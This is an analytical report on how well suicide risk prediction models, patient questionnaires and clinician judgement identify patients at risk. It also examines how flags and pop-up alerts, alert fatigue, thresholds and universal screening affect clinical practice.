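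A different approach is to collect new data as a patient's state changes. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, but health records are updated when someone visits a clinic. *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing* (Czyz, King and colleagues, 2023) followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after an emergency department visit. The participants answered four short surveys a day on their phones and wore a sensor wristband. Their answers predicted the next day's suicidal ideation well. The wristband data predicted it poorly, and combining the two did not give good predictions either. Surveys depend on patients' willingness to answer them.

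A much larger phone study, led by the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock, predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they occurred, according to the university's own account, FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026). It also predicted 87% of "suicide-related events", which include hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. The participants were adults who had received emergency psychiatric care and young people aged 12 to 19 who had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After discharge, they received up to six surveys a day for three months and one a day for the next three. Each survey had three questions about suicidal thinking and 17 about emotions, and the model also used the time people took to open and complete it. Agitation was a much stronger warning sign than depression, and each extra point of agitation on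 a ten-point scale raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%.

The 75% figure is the system's sensitivity, the share of suicide attempts it predicted. A system could reach 100% by issuing a warning for every patient every week. The university's account gives no specificity, PPV or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the warnings would be wrong.

It is possible to work out what different specificities would mean. Spittal and colleagues' figure of 2.1% for self-harm in the four weeks after psychiatric discharge comes to roughly 0.5% a week. At that base rate, a sensitivity of 75% would give these results:

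| Specificity (assumed) | LR+ | PPV | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 | 2% | 50 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 4% | 25 |
| 95% | 15 | 7% | 13 |
| 99% | 75 | 28% | 2.5 |

The base rate may have been higher among Nock's participants, because all of them had recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A higher base rate would improve the figures in every row. But a weekly forecast gives each patient many chances of a false alarm. At 90% specificity, someone who never attempts suicide would receive two or three false warnings in six months.

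The 75% may also leave out some attempts. *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations on Compact State Spaces* (2025), a methods paper that uses data from Nock's project, reports that 623 people enrolled. *Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a sample with the same make-up and reports that 503 of them, about four in five, submitted at least one survey. That paper and *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data* (2025) both analyse only events that occurred within seven days after a survey. If Nock's team did the same, an attempt by someone who had stopped answering would not count as a miss, and the sensitivity across all patients would be lower than 75%. Participants also received a dollar for each survey they submitted, which an ordinary clinic might not offer.

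The 87% is also harder to interpret than the 75% because staff watched the answers in real time and intervened when someone reported a high intention to act. If that prevented an attempt, a correct warning would look like a false alarm. If it led to a hospital admission, the admission could count as a suicide-related event that the model had predicted, even though the patient's survey answers had helped cause it.

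## Do the scores tell clinicians anything they do not already know?

A correct flag is useful only if it changes what the clinician knows or does. Suppose a model flags a patient who will attempt suicide within 90 days. If the clinician already considers that patient high-risk and has planned care accordingly, the flag adds nothing, although it still counts as a success in measures of accuracy. If the clinician had not recognised the risk, the flag is a reason to ask about it. The clinic will still miss patients if the model does not flag them and the clinician does not recognise their risk. Sensitivity and PPV do not distinguish these cases because they are calculated from flags and outcomes, without the clinician's own assessment.

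### What is already in the record

Risk models use the same history that clinicians have long treated as warning signs, so they are likely to flag patients whom clinicians would already consider at risk. Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors*, tested this for the Mental Health Research Network models on 27 million outpatient visits. They looked for three events in the 12 months before each visit: a self-harm diagnosis, an emergency visit with a mental health diagnosis, and a hospital admission with a mental health diagnosis. In the 2% of specialty visits with the highest predicted risk of a suicide attempt, 99% of patients had at least one of the three. In general medical clinics, the figure was 90%. For the models that predict suicide deaths, the figures were 93% and 79%.

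Cruz and colleagues conclude that these models would flag patients whom clinicians traditionally consider high-risk. But many patients the models do not flag have similar histories. In 21% of all specialty visits, or about 3.3 million, the patient had been to an emergency department with a mental health diagnosis in the past year. That is almost eleven times as many visits as in the top 2%. A clinician who treated all these patients as high-risk would be overwhelmed, so a model can still help by ranking them by risk.

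Clinicians also do not always know what is in a patient's record. Cruz and colleagues point out that they may be unaware of earlier self-harm or psychiatric admissions. Conversely, a clinician can see a patient's behaviour getting worse before the record, and therefore the score, reflects it.

### What patients say when asked

Many clinics already ask patients about suicidal thoughts, usually through item 9 of the PHQ-9. In *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* (2016), Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues followed 391,492 US veterans for up to two years after they completed the questionnaire. Of the 310 who died by suicide, 222 (72%) had answered "not at all" to item 9 on their most recent questionnaire. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, the veterans' service cites this figure as one of its reasons for using risk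 models.

Answers to item 9 do carry information about suicide risk. The suicide rate was 44 per 100,000 person-years among veterans who answered "not at all" and 176 among those who answered "nearly every day". But 88% of patients answered "not at all", so most of the deaths occurred in that group despite its lower rate. If a clinic flags every patient who gives any other answer, the sensitivity is 28% and the likelihood ratio is 2.3. REACH VET had a much higher likelihood ratio, about 19, but it flagged only 0.1% of patients, compared with 12% for item 9, and missed far more of the deaths. These figures alone are not enough to determine which tool is better.

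Many of the 72% may have been telling the truth rather than hiding suicidal thoughts, because item 9 covers the past two weeks and nearly six in ten of the 222 died more than six months after answering it. Still, 31 veterans died within 30 days of their last questionnaire, and 19 of them had answered "not at all".

A team led by Julie Richards at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, looked for adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire (*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, 2018). Of the 42 they found, 26 agreed to an interview (Psychiatric News, 2018). Some had not been having suicidal thoughts at the time of the visit. Others had kept quiet because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2019). Some attempts followed new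 suicidal thoughts that arose under the influence of alcohol or drugs (NEJM Journal Watch), so no questionnaire could have detected those thoughts weeks earlier.

Fear of being sent to hospital also keeps some people in psychotherapy from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Nearly half of the clients in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* who concealed such thoughts said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The way a service asks may also matter. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes research in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Such a large change suggests that many people find it easier to report these thoughts on an app than to a person, though some may have felt better by the time of the interview.

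### Comparing models with clinicians and questionnaires

Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records*, compared three sources of information about 1,818 adults whom psychiatric staff had seen in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The treating clinician estimated how likely the patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six months if untreated. The patient spent about 25 minutes answering 67 to 97 questions on a tablet and doing two reaction-time tests. A model produced a risk score from the patient's earlier health records. The researchers built predictions from each source and each combination of sources, and tested them on 30% of the patients.

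| Source of information | AUC, attempt within 1 month | AUC, attempt within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Adding the records to the clinician's assessment raised the AUC by 0.08 at one month and 0.07 at six months. Adding the records to the patient's answers raised it by only 0.01 and 0.02, less than the standard error of the estimates. The records therefore contained useful information that the clinicians' assessments lacked, but detailed questions to the patient were more informative. The questionnaire could also be much shorter. With the records score and only 20 of the patient's answers, the AUC was 0.77 at one month and 0.78 at six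 months.

Using that shorter version, the researchers found that the 29% of patients with the highest predicted risk made 65% of the suicide attempts in the following month. Of this group, 31% made an attempt (the PPV). Nock and colleagues consider a PPV of this size high enough to act on. However, it reflects the high rate of attempts in this setting more than the model's ability to identify who is at risk. About 13% of all the patients attempted suicide within a month, and the likelihood ratio is only about 2.8.

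The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. They often recommended admission for patients they considered high-risk, and if admission prevented an attempt, a sound judgement would be counted as an error. Nock and colleagues think this bias may be slight, because the evidence that hospitalisation prevents suicide is weak. The design may also favour the questionnaire. The researchers learned of some attempts only from patients' answers to follow-up surveys, and people who are candid in one survey are probably more candid in the next. About 40% of patients did not complete the one-month survey.

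A much larger study from the same hospital group gave models only the information that clinicians had written down. Nonacs (2025) summarises the work, led by Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and Taylor Burke, in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*. The study covered 89,957 patients whom 2,577 clinicians assessed at 12 hospitals between 2019 and 2023. After a structured interview, each clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared that single rating with models that used all 87 items in the clinicians' assessment forms.

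| Setting | Attempt within 90 days | AUC, clinician's rating | AUC, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The gain of 0.10 to 0.16 came from weighing the same facts differently. Part of it may come from the rating scale, because two patients rated "moderate" count as a tie, while a model can give them different scores. Clinicians may also have used the ratings to decide on immediate care rather than to forecast the next 90 days. The study also counted only attempts that led to an emergency visit with the right diagnosis code.

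If we again assume that the scores follow bell curves and set the threshold at 95% specificity, the gain would raise sensitivity in the emergency department from about 10% to 26% and the PPV from about 5% to 11%. In outpatient clinics, where the AUC is higher but attempts are rare, the PPV would rise only from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

After a structured evaluation, the veterans' service also asks clinicians for an overall rating of low, intermediate or high for both acute risk (the near future) and chronic risk (the longer term). *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* examined 269,374 of these evaluations, covering 153,736 patients, from November 2019 to December 2020. Patients rated at high acute risk died by suicide within 30 days at 3.2 times the rate of those rated low. But clinicians had rated both kinds of risk as low for 133 of the 385 patients who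 died by suicide within a year of an evaluation.

When the researchers adjusted for the individual items in the evaluation, demographic factors and diagnoses, neither rating was clearly associated with suicide in the next 30 days. A high chronic rating was still associated with 1.7 times the risk over a year. The clinicians' overall judgement may therefore have added something to the recorded facts over a year, but there was little sign that it did over 30 days. Only 144 evaluations preceded a suicide within 30 days, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers suggest that algorithms could help clinicians weigh the answers, but they did not test one, so the study gives no figure for any gain in accuracy.

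Researchers can also measure what a model adds by combining it with a screening questionnaire. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, did this for 120,398 visits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Nurses typically asked the Columbia screener's questions face to face, while a model used each patient's record to calculate a score that nobody was shown. For a suicide attempt within 30 days, the AUC was 0.82 for the screening answers and 0.73 for the model. Combining the two raised the AUC to between 0.87 and 0.89.

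Little of that improvement was among the patients a clinic would be likely to flag. When the researchers flagged about 5% of visits, the screening answers alone identified 73% of the attempts, and the combined versions identified 70% to 76%. The combination mainly helped to rank the large majority of patients who had answered no to every question and so had the same screening result.

Flagging every visit at which the patient reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour identified 69% of the attempts, and the other 31% followed visits at which the patient reported none. Flagging the top 25% of visits on the combined score identified 82% to 84%. That is roughly 30 more attempts for about 25,000 more flags, and it still missed about one attempt in six.

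### What happened when clinicians saw the flags

Kaiser Permanente Washington tested whether a flag from a risk model adds anything in routine visits at one of its mental health clinics. The clinic already gave patients a PHQ-9 before each visit, and used the Columbia scale with those who answered "more than half the days" or more often on item 9. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, in which clinicians were also meant to complete the scale whenever a Mental Health Research Network model estimated a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days at 3% or more.

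Between December 2019 and mid-March 2020, the model flagged 161 of 4,789 visits:

| Patient's answer to item 9 | Flagged visits | Columbia scale completed |
|---|---|---|
| "More than half the days" or "nearly every day" | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| "Not at all" or "several days" | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| No answer | 29 | 1 (3%) |

In 57 of the flagged visits (35%), the questionnaire had already identified the patient. In the other 104, an assessment was due because of the flag, not the questionnaire, but clinicians completed only 11. In 50 of those 104 visits, the clinician could already see that the patient had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on "several days". In the remaining 54, a third of all flagged visits, item 9 had given no warning.

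The model would have been a poor replacement for the questionnaire. Patients reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm at 462 visits, and the model flagged only 57 of these. Richards and colleagues did not report how many flagged patients later attempted suicide, so it is unclear whether the model's other flags identified people at risk or were mostly false alarms.

Richards and colleagues conclude that the flag was simple and inexpensive but not effective. It appeared in the clinician's schedule and, unlike a pop-up alert, did not require a response. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports that some clinicians never saw the flag because they had not switched on the display. The low completion rate therefore reflects how the clinic introduced the flag more than what clinicians could have learned from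 it.

Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators there and at two other US health systems. At one of these, HealthPartners in Minnesota, case managers were trying a different approach and telephoned patients from a weekly list of those in the top 2.5% of predicted risk. The other had not yet introduced a model. Sixty per cent of interviewees had a favourable first impression of the model, about a quarter had mixed feelings, and four people thought it was unhelpful or added little.

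Some case managers said the list named patients who were already receiving all the support available. One suspected that the model was responding to medication changes or additional providers, which for some patients were signs of progress. One clinician in Washington was more worried about the patients who were not flagged, some of whom had "a ton of previous hospitalizations or attempts". Clinicians could not see which predictors had produced a score, so they had no easy way to tell whether it reflected something they had missed or left out something they knew. A clinician who defers to the score in such a case may be worse informed than before.

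A flag can still be useful when the clinician already knows the patient, if it leads to a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. One HealthPartners case manager had not always asked patients directly about suicidal thoughts. When the case manager did so for the project, they found that most patients were comfortable with the question and that the answers were sometimes surprising.

HealthPartners' list at first included people who had never joined the case management programme, but case managers had trouble reaching them by telephone. The project's managers then restricted the list to patients who had been active in the programme within the past two years. After that, more of the calls led to a completed assessment, but the project no longer reached the people whose risk the staff were least likely to know about.

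Garriga and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, used the records of 17,122 patients to predict a crisis within 28 days, and asked clinicians in Birmingham, England, to judge live predictions. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and, at 85% specificity, a sensitivity of 58%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. The outcome covered many kinds of mental health crisis, so these results do not show how well the model would predict suicide attempts or deaths.

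During a six-month trial in practice, clinicians rated the predictions as valuable in 64% of cases, either for managing their caseload or for reducing the risk of a crisis. This is more encouraging than the experience in Washington, but clinicians could find a prediction valuable without learning anything new from it, for example if it helped them decide which familiar patients to see first. The ratings also record only clinicians' opinions, so they don't show whether the predictions led to fewer crises.

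## What happens when a score sets off an alert?

At Kaiser Permanente Washington, clinicians rarely acted on a flag that appeared in their schedule and required no response. An alternative is an interruptive alert, a pop-up in the health record that the clinician must answer or dismiss before continuing. Pop-ups are hard to miss, but clinicians already see many of them about drug interactions, overdue tests and missing paperwork. After dismissing many of these, they may dismiss one about suicide just as quickly.

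### How alert fatigue arises

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many useless ones. Hospitals usually track it through the override rate, the share of displayed alerts that staff dismiss or do not act on. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) counted about 3.7 million interruptive (pop-up) alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Of some 1,500 different alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode about 95% of the pop-ups from those 11 and 75% of the rest.

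One of the 11 alerts prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment for inpatients who might have suicidal ideation. It appeared 141,431 times in six months, or nearly 800 times a day, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time. A panel of clinical and technical staff blamed the design. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's problem list could trigger the alert even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and nurses could not act on the request from within the pop-up.

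Override rates for suicide alerts are rarely published, and this one comes from an alert triggered by a fixed rule rather than a risk model. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, found that none of the studies it covered had examined alert burden or how to set a threshold that suits a clinic's workflow. Nearly everything known about alert fatigue therefore comes from other kinds of alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for drug alerts and warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss true ones too. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitors, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts found mainly negative effects, and some nurses had deliberately switched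 the alarms off.

Clinicians may dismiss a pop-up because it is irrelevant, which is the right response, or because they have stopped reading the alerts. A high override rate therefore does not prove alert fatigue. Better evidence would be a drop in responses as alerts accumulate.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for that pattern among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and blood tests, and accepted about a fifth of them. The researchers tested two explanations. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort into relevant and irrelevant. The other was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have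 been seeing it.

The results favoured overload over desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But the evidence on desensitisation is mixed, because Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians without experimentally varying the number of alerts, so the 30% figure may partly reflect other differences between clinicians.

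Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), suggest that alert fatigue can take several forms. A pop-up addresses only the first of the three problems the doctors described: failing to notice alerts, handling them with mental shortcuts, and having to spend too much effort working out what they meant.

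### The Vanderbilt model and trial

The best evidence on suicide alerts driven by a risk model comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Its model, VSAIL, uses diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic data to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The developers trained it on 3,250 patients with a confirmed suicide attempt and 12,695 with none. Attempts made up a fifth of that sample, so the team had to rescale the model's estimates to match the lower rate in practice.

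From 2019 the model ran without alerting clinicians, as it did when Wilimitis and colleagues compared it with face-to-face screening. Walsh and colleagues checked how well ten months of these scores, from hospital wards, emergency care and day surgery, predicted suicide attempts and suicidal ideation. The AUC was 0.80 for attempts and 0.84 for ideation. Among visits with scores in the highest band, about 1 in 23 was followed by recorded suicidal ideation within 30 days, and 1 in 271 by a recorded attempt. The model did much worse in psychiatric settings, where the AUC for attempts was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

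The team then tested two ways of showing the score to clinicians in a randomised trial (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). The trial took place in three groups of neurology clinics, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive problems. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a raised risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient.

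Between August 2022 and February 2023, the clinics had 7,732 visits. The model calculated a score at check-in, and if the estimated risk was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. This happened at 596 visits (8%), by 561 patients. In one arm, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record, and the clinician could hover over them to see more. In the other arm, the clinician also got a pop-up. Both alerts led to a form for the Columbia scale, which the team had added because neurologists asked for an easier way to document an assessment.

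| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal ideation or attempt recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The pop-up clearly got more attention, with a rate of decisions to screen about 11 times higher. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

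Documented assessments are a safer measure than decisions to screen. At 58 of the 121 visits where a clinician chose to screen after the pop-up appeared, two reviewers found no assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording them, and others may have clicked just to close the pop-up. With the icon alone, clinicians chose to screen far less often, but they documented an assessment in 11 of the 12 cases.

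The trial had no arm without an alert, so it can show that a pop-up works better than an icon, but not how much either adds to ordinary care. For a rough comparison, the researchers searched the previous year's notes for similar patients in the same clinics and found an assessment at 64 of 832 visits (8%). Based on those figures, 100 pop-ups would produce about 14 additional documented assessments. The icon's rate of 4% was lower than the previous year's, so this comparison gives no reason to think the icon helped.

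The trial also doesn't show how clinicians would respond after years of such pop-ups. It lasted six months and involved 71 clinicians, who saw about four pop-ups each on average. That is too few to cause much fatigue, and the 42% may partly reflect novelty. Clinicians left optional comments at 40 visits, mostly to record whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. They called the alert inappropriate for the patient in only four comments.

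No suicidal events were recorded in either arm, even though clinicians hardly ever screened patients in the icon arm, so the absence of events is not evidence that the alerts prevented any. It does suggest that the model overestimated risk. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies roughly 20 suicide attempts after 596 visits. With none recorded, a true rate much above 0.5% is unlikely. The reviewers would have missed attempts treated elsewhere if nobody told Vanderbilt about them, but probably not as many as 20. In the earlier silent test, patients with an estimated risk of 2% or more in settings without universal screening had a recorded attempt rate of only 0.45%.

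A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on suicide attempts. Suppose 0.45% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and the alert prevents a quarter of those attempts. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial would need about 98,000 flagged visits to detect this effect, which would take the Vanderbilt neurology clinics some 80 years. The trial that Stumbo and colleagues describe compares flags with usual care in mental health clinics, where attempts are more common, and counts attempts over 90 and 180 days.

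A suicide pop-up might also make clinicians pay less attention to their other alerts. The findings of Ancker and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect. If each additional reminder per visit really causes a 30% fall in acceptance, a pop-up at 8% of visits would lower acceptance of the other alerts by about 3%, and a pop-up at every visit would lower it by 30%. The clinic would therefore have good reason to be selective about when the pop-up appears, even if each one took only a few seconds to answer.

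### What each threshold costs in missed cases

The silent test shows the price of that selectivity. In the settings where staff did not already screen everyone, the model made 65,398 predictions, of which 58 were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. Adding up the published bands of scores gives these results:

| Threshold | Visits flagged | Attempts flagged | Attempts missed | Flags per attempt |
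|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,517 (10%) | 29 | 29 | 225 |
| 1% | 13,012 (20%) | 46 | 12 | 283 |
| 0.6% | 19,594 (30%) | 54 | 4 | 363 |

At the threshold used in the trial, the model would have missed half of the attempts. At a lower threshold of 1%, it would have raised twice as many flags and missed only a fifth of the attempts.

Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how clinicians react to the extra alerts. Suppose they document an assessment after 22% of pop-ups, as in the trial, and are no more likely to do so for patients who will attempt suicide than for others. They would then document an assessment before about 11% of attempts at the 2% threshold, and before 17% at the 1% threshold if their response rate stayed the same. But the 1% threshold produces twice as many pop-ups. If that pushed the response rate below about 14%, clinicians would document fewer assessments of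 people who go on to attempt suicide than at the 2% threshold. No study has measured how quickly the response rate falls as the number of suicide alerts rises, so a clinic can't yet calculate the best threshold.

In settings with universal screening, changing the threshold would have helped much less, because the model ranked patients poorly there. The highest-scoring band had 7 attempts in 3,155 visits, nearly the same rate as a band in the middle, which had 7 in 3,153.

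Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, made similar calculations for a whole health system. They applied the Mental Health Research Network model for suicide attempts to a year of mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 4.3 million members. The data covered 1.4 million visits by 254,779 patients. The researchers counted how many alerts there would have been on each weekday, without sending any.

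| Threshold | Median alerts a day, all visits | Median alerts a day, first visits only | Attempts missed, all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 162 | 2 | 59% |
| 99th percentile | 14 | 0 | about 83% |
| 99.5th percentile | 4 | 0 | about 90% |

The 59% is Kaiser's own figure, based on a sensitivity of 41.3%. Kline-Simon and colleagues give no sensitivity for the two higher thresholds, so those rows use Simon and colleagues' results for specialty visits. Sensitivity there was 16.8% for the top 1% and about 10% for the top 0.5%, the latter calculated from their other figures.

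The region had about 5,400 mental health visits on a typical weekday, so 162 alerts a day would have meant an alert at only about 1 visit in 33. The PPV at this threshold was 6.4%, so about 15 of every 16 alerts were false alarms. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile would remove more than 90% of the alerts but increase missed attempts by about 40%.

The daily counts are too low if the percentiles refer to Kaiser's own visits. By definition, 1% of visits score above the 99th percentile, which would be about 54 a day instead of 14. The cut-off scores may instead have come from the model's original data, where high scores may have been more common. If so, the higher thresholds flagged far fewer than 1% and 0.5% of Kaiser's visits and would have missed even more attempts than the table shows. A health service that plans its staffing around a percentile should first count how many alerts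 the cut-off produces in its own records.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Silencing repeat alerts seems to have a much smaller downside than raising the threshold. Patients in the Kaiser study had a median of 11 visits, so many of the 162 daily alerts must have been for patients the model had already flagged. Ancker and colleagues found that repeats were among the alerts most closely linked to a poor response.

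However, the fall from 162 alerts a day to 2 exaggerates how much a service could reduce alerts. Kline-Simon and colleagues counted an alert only if it came at a patient's first visit, so someone whose score first crossed the threshold at a sixth visit would not have set one off. A sensible rule would show the alert at the first *flagged* visit. This would produce more than two a day, though they do not report how many. The median may also understate the number of alerts early in the study. Patients at high risk tend to visit often, so their first visits would have clustered in the opening weeks, leaving few for a typical day later in the year.

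Silencing every repeat alert would be risky, because a patient can get worse after the first one. A service could allow a new alert when the score rises sharply or after a set number of weeks. This would still prevent some repeat alerts, but nobody has tested such a rule for suicide alerts.

Another option is to send the flags to a coordinator, as the veterans' service does in REACH VET. Case managers at HealthPartners have worked from a similar list since 2019. A coordinator spares the treating clinician an interruption and can recognise patients who have already been on the list. One or two people might manage the 14 alerts a day at Kaiser's 99th percentile, but 162 a day would require a team. The main disadvantage is that the patient has left and, as HealthPartners found, may be hard to reach by telephone, whereas a clinician who sees a pop-up can ask about suicidal thoughts straight away.

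Better design may make the remaining alerts more useful. The Mayo Clinic panel's criticisms suggest that the trigger for its suicide alert should reflect why the patient is in hospital, and that the alert should include a button for requesting the assessment. Vanderbilt built its form into the alert from the start, which may help explain why clinicians responded to 42% of its pop-ups and only 2% of Mayo's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Mayo's nurses saw hundreds of these alerts a day and Vanderbilt's clinicians saw very few.

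Some designs fall between an icon and a pop-up. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a trial on opioid overdose that puts a passive flag in the patient's record. In one arm, clinicians also get nudges that require them to make an active choice or justify their decision. If the nudges work, a similar design might improve on the 4% response to Vanderbilt's icon without interrupting every flagged visit.

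*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists three other proposals for alerts in general: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason when someone overrides a serious one, and using software that learns which alerts each clinician ignores and suppresses them. Each has shown promise only at single sites. The last would be a poor choice for suicide risk because clinicians may dismiss hundreds of false alarms for every correct flag, and software that learned from those dismissals could suppress the correct flag too.

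### Asking every patient instead

A clinic can avoid risk-model alerts by asking every patient about suicide. Parkland Health, a large public health system in Dallas, has done this since February 2015 in its emergency department, inpatient units and outpatient clinics. The programme's leader explained in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universal Screening Can Help Identify People at Risk for Suicide* (2022) that people who die by suicide are more likely to have seen a primary care or emergency clinician than a psychiatric one in the months before, and that those clinicians often do not detect the risk. A hospital that screens only psychiatric patients will therefore miss many of these people.

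*Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises a study of 5.2 million visits, published in October 2026, that compared the five years before the universal screening programme with the five years after. Staff identified suicide risk at 0.7% of visits before the programme and 3.5% after. In outpatient clinics, the rate rose fortyfold, from 0.04% to 1.6%. The relative increases were largest among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and those who paid for their own care or relied on charity.

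Some of the increase had other causes. A nearby psychiatric facility closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland, and people who came often could be counted several times. Staff still identified risk at fewer than 1% of visits by Spanish-speaking patients. The figures also do not show how many of the patients identified would have attempted suicide, or whether the screening prevented any attempts.

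Parkland completes 40,000 to 50,000 screenings a month, according to the medical news service MDedge. If each takes one minute, as Walsh and colleagues assumed in the silent test, screening takes about 750 hours a month, or the full-time work of roughly five people. At a positive rate of 3.5%, staff would also have about 1,600 positive results a month to follow up. The Parkland researchers consider the programme feasible even in a busy system with limited resources, but they say the cost of those follow-up evaluations needs careful study.

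Other health systems have shown that staff can screen nearly everyone. In *Evaluation of a Universal Suicide Risk Screening Program*, 22 facilities screened patients at 94.6% of almost 1.3 million visits. The US children's emergency department described earlier screened 84.8%. Among its patients who returned within six months, those rated high-risk were 15.5 times as likely to have made a suicide attempt as those rated at minimal risk, according to *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*.

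Following up a positive answer is harder than asking the question. In 2018 and 2019, the veterans' service asked 4.1 million outpatients item 9 of the PHQ-9, and 142,632 of them (3.5%) gave a positive answer. Staff were then supposed to use the Columbia screener, but *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* reports that 45,406 of these patients, nearly a third, never received it. Only 17,000 patients, 0.4% of everyone asked, were positive on both. Universal screening can therefore lose patients between steps. Similarly, clinicians at Vanderbilt chose to screen patients and then documented no assessment.

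In an account published by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Colin Walsh, who led the Vanderbilt trial, argues that universal screening "isn't practical in every setting". The model reduced the number of patients the neurology clinics were prompted to screen from about 60 to about five each working day. For every 1,000 visits, showing a pop-up for every flagged patient would produce 77 pop-ups and, at the trial's rates, about 17 documented assessments. Parkland's outpatient clinics would instead screen all 1,000 patients and identify about 16 as at risk. The two groups of patients are very different, but the comparison shows how much of the reduction in screening in Tennessee came from not asking patients below the model's threshold. Those patients received no prompt, and the trial did not follow them up to see how many were at risk.

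The case for screening everyone is strongest where suicidal thoughts are common. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that recent evidence supports universal screening in emergency departments and specialty mental health services. It says that in settings where suicidal behaviour is rarer, such as primary care, current recommendations favour screening patients who show some sign of risk. At one hospital in the south-eastern United States, about 2% of adults aged 25 and over screened positive on admission to the emergency department or a ward, compared with 6% of patients aged 12 to 24 (*Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, 2026).

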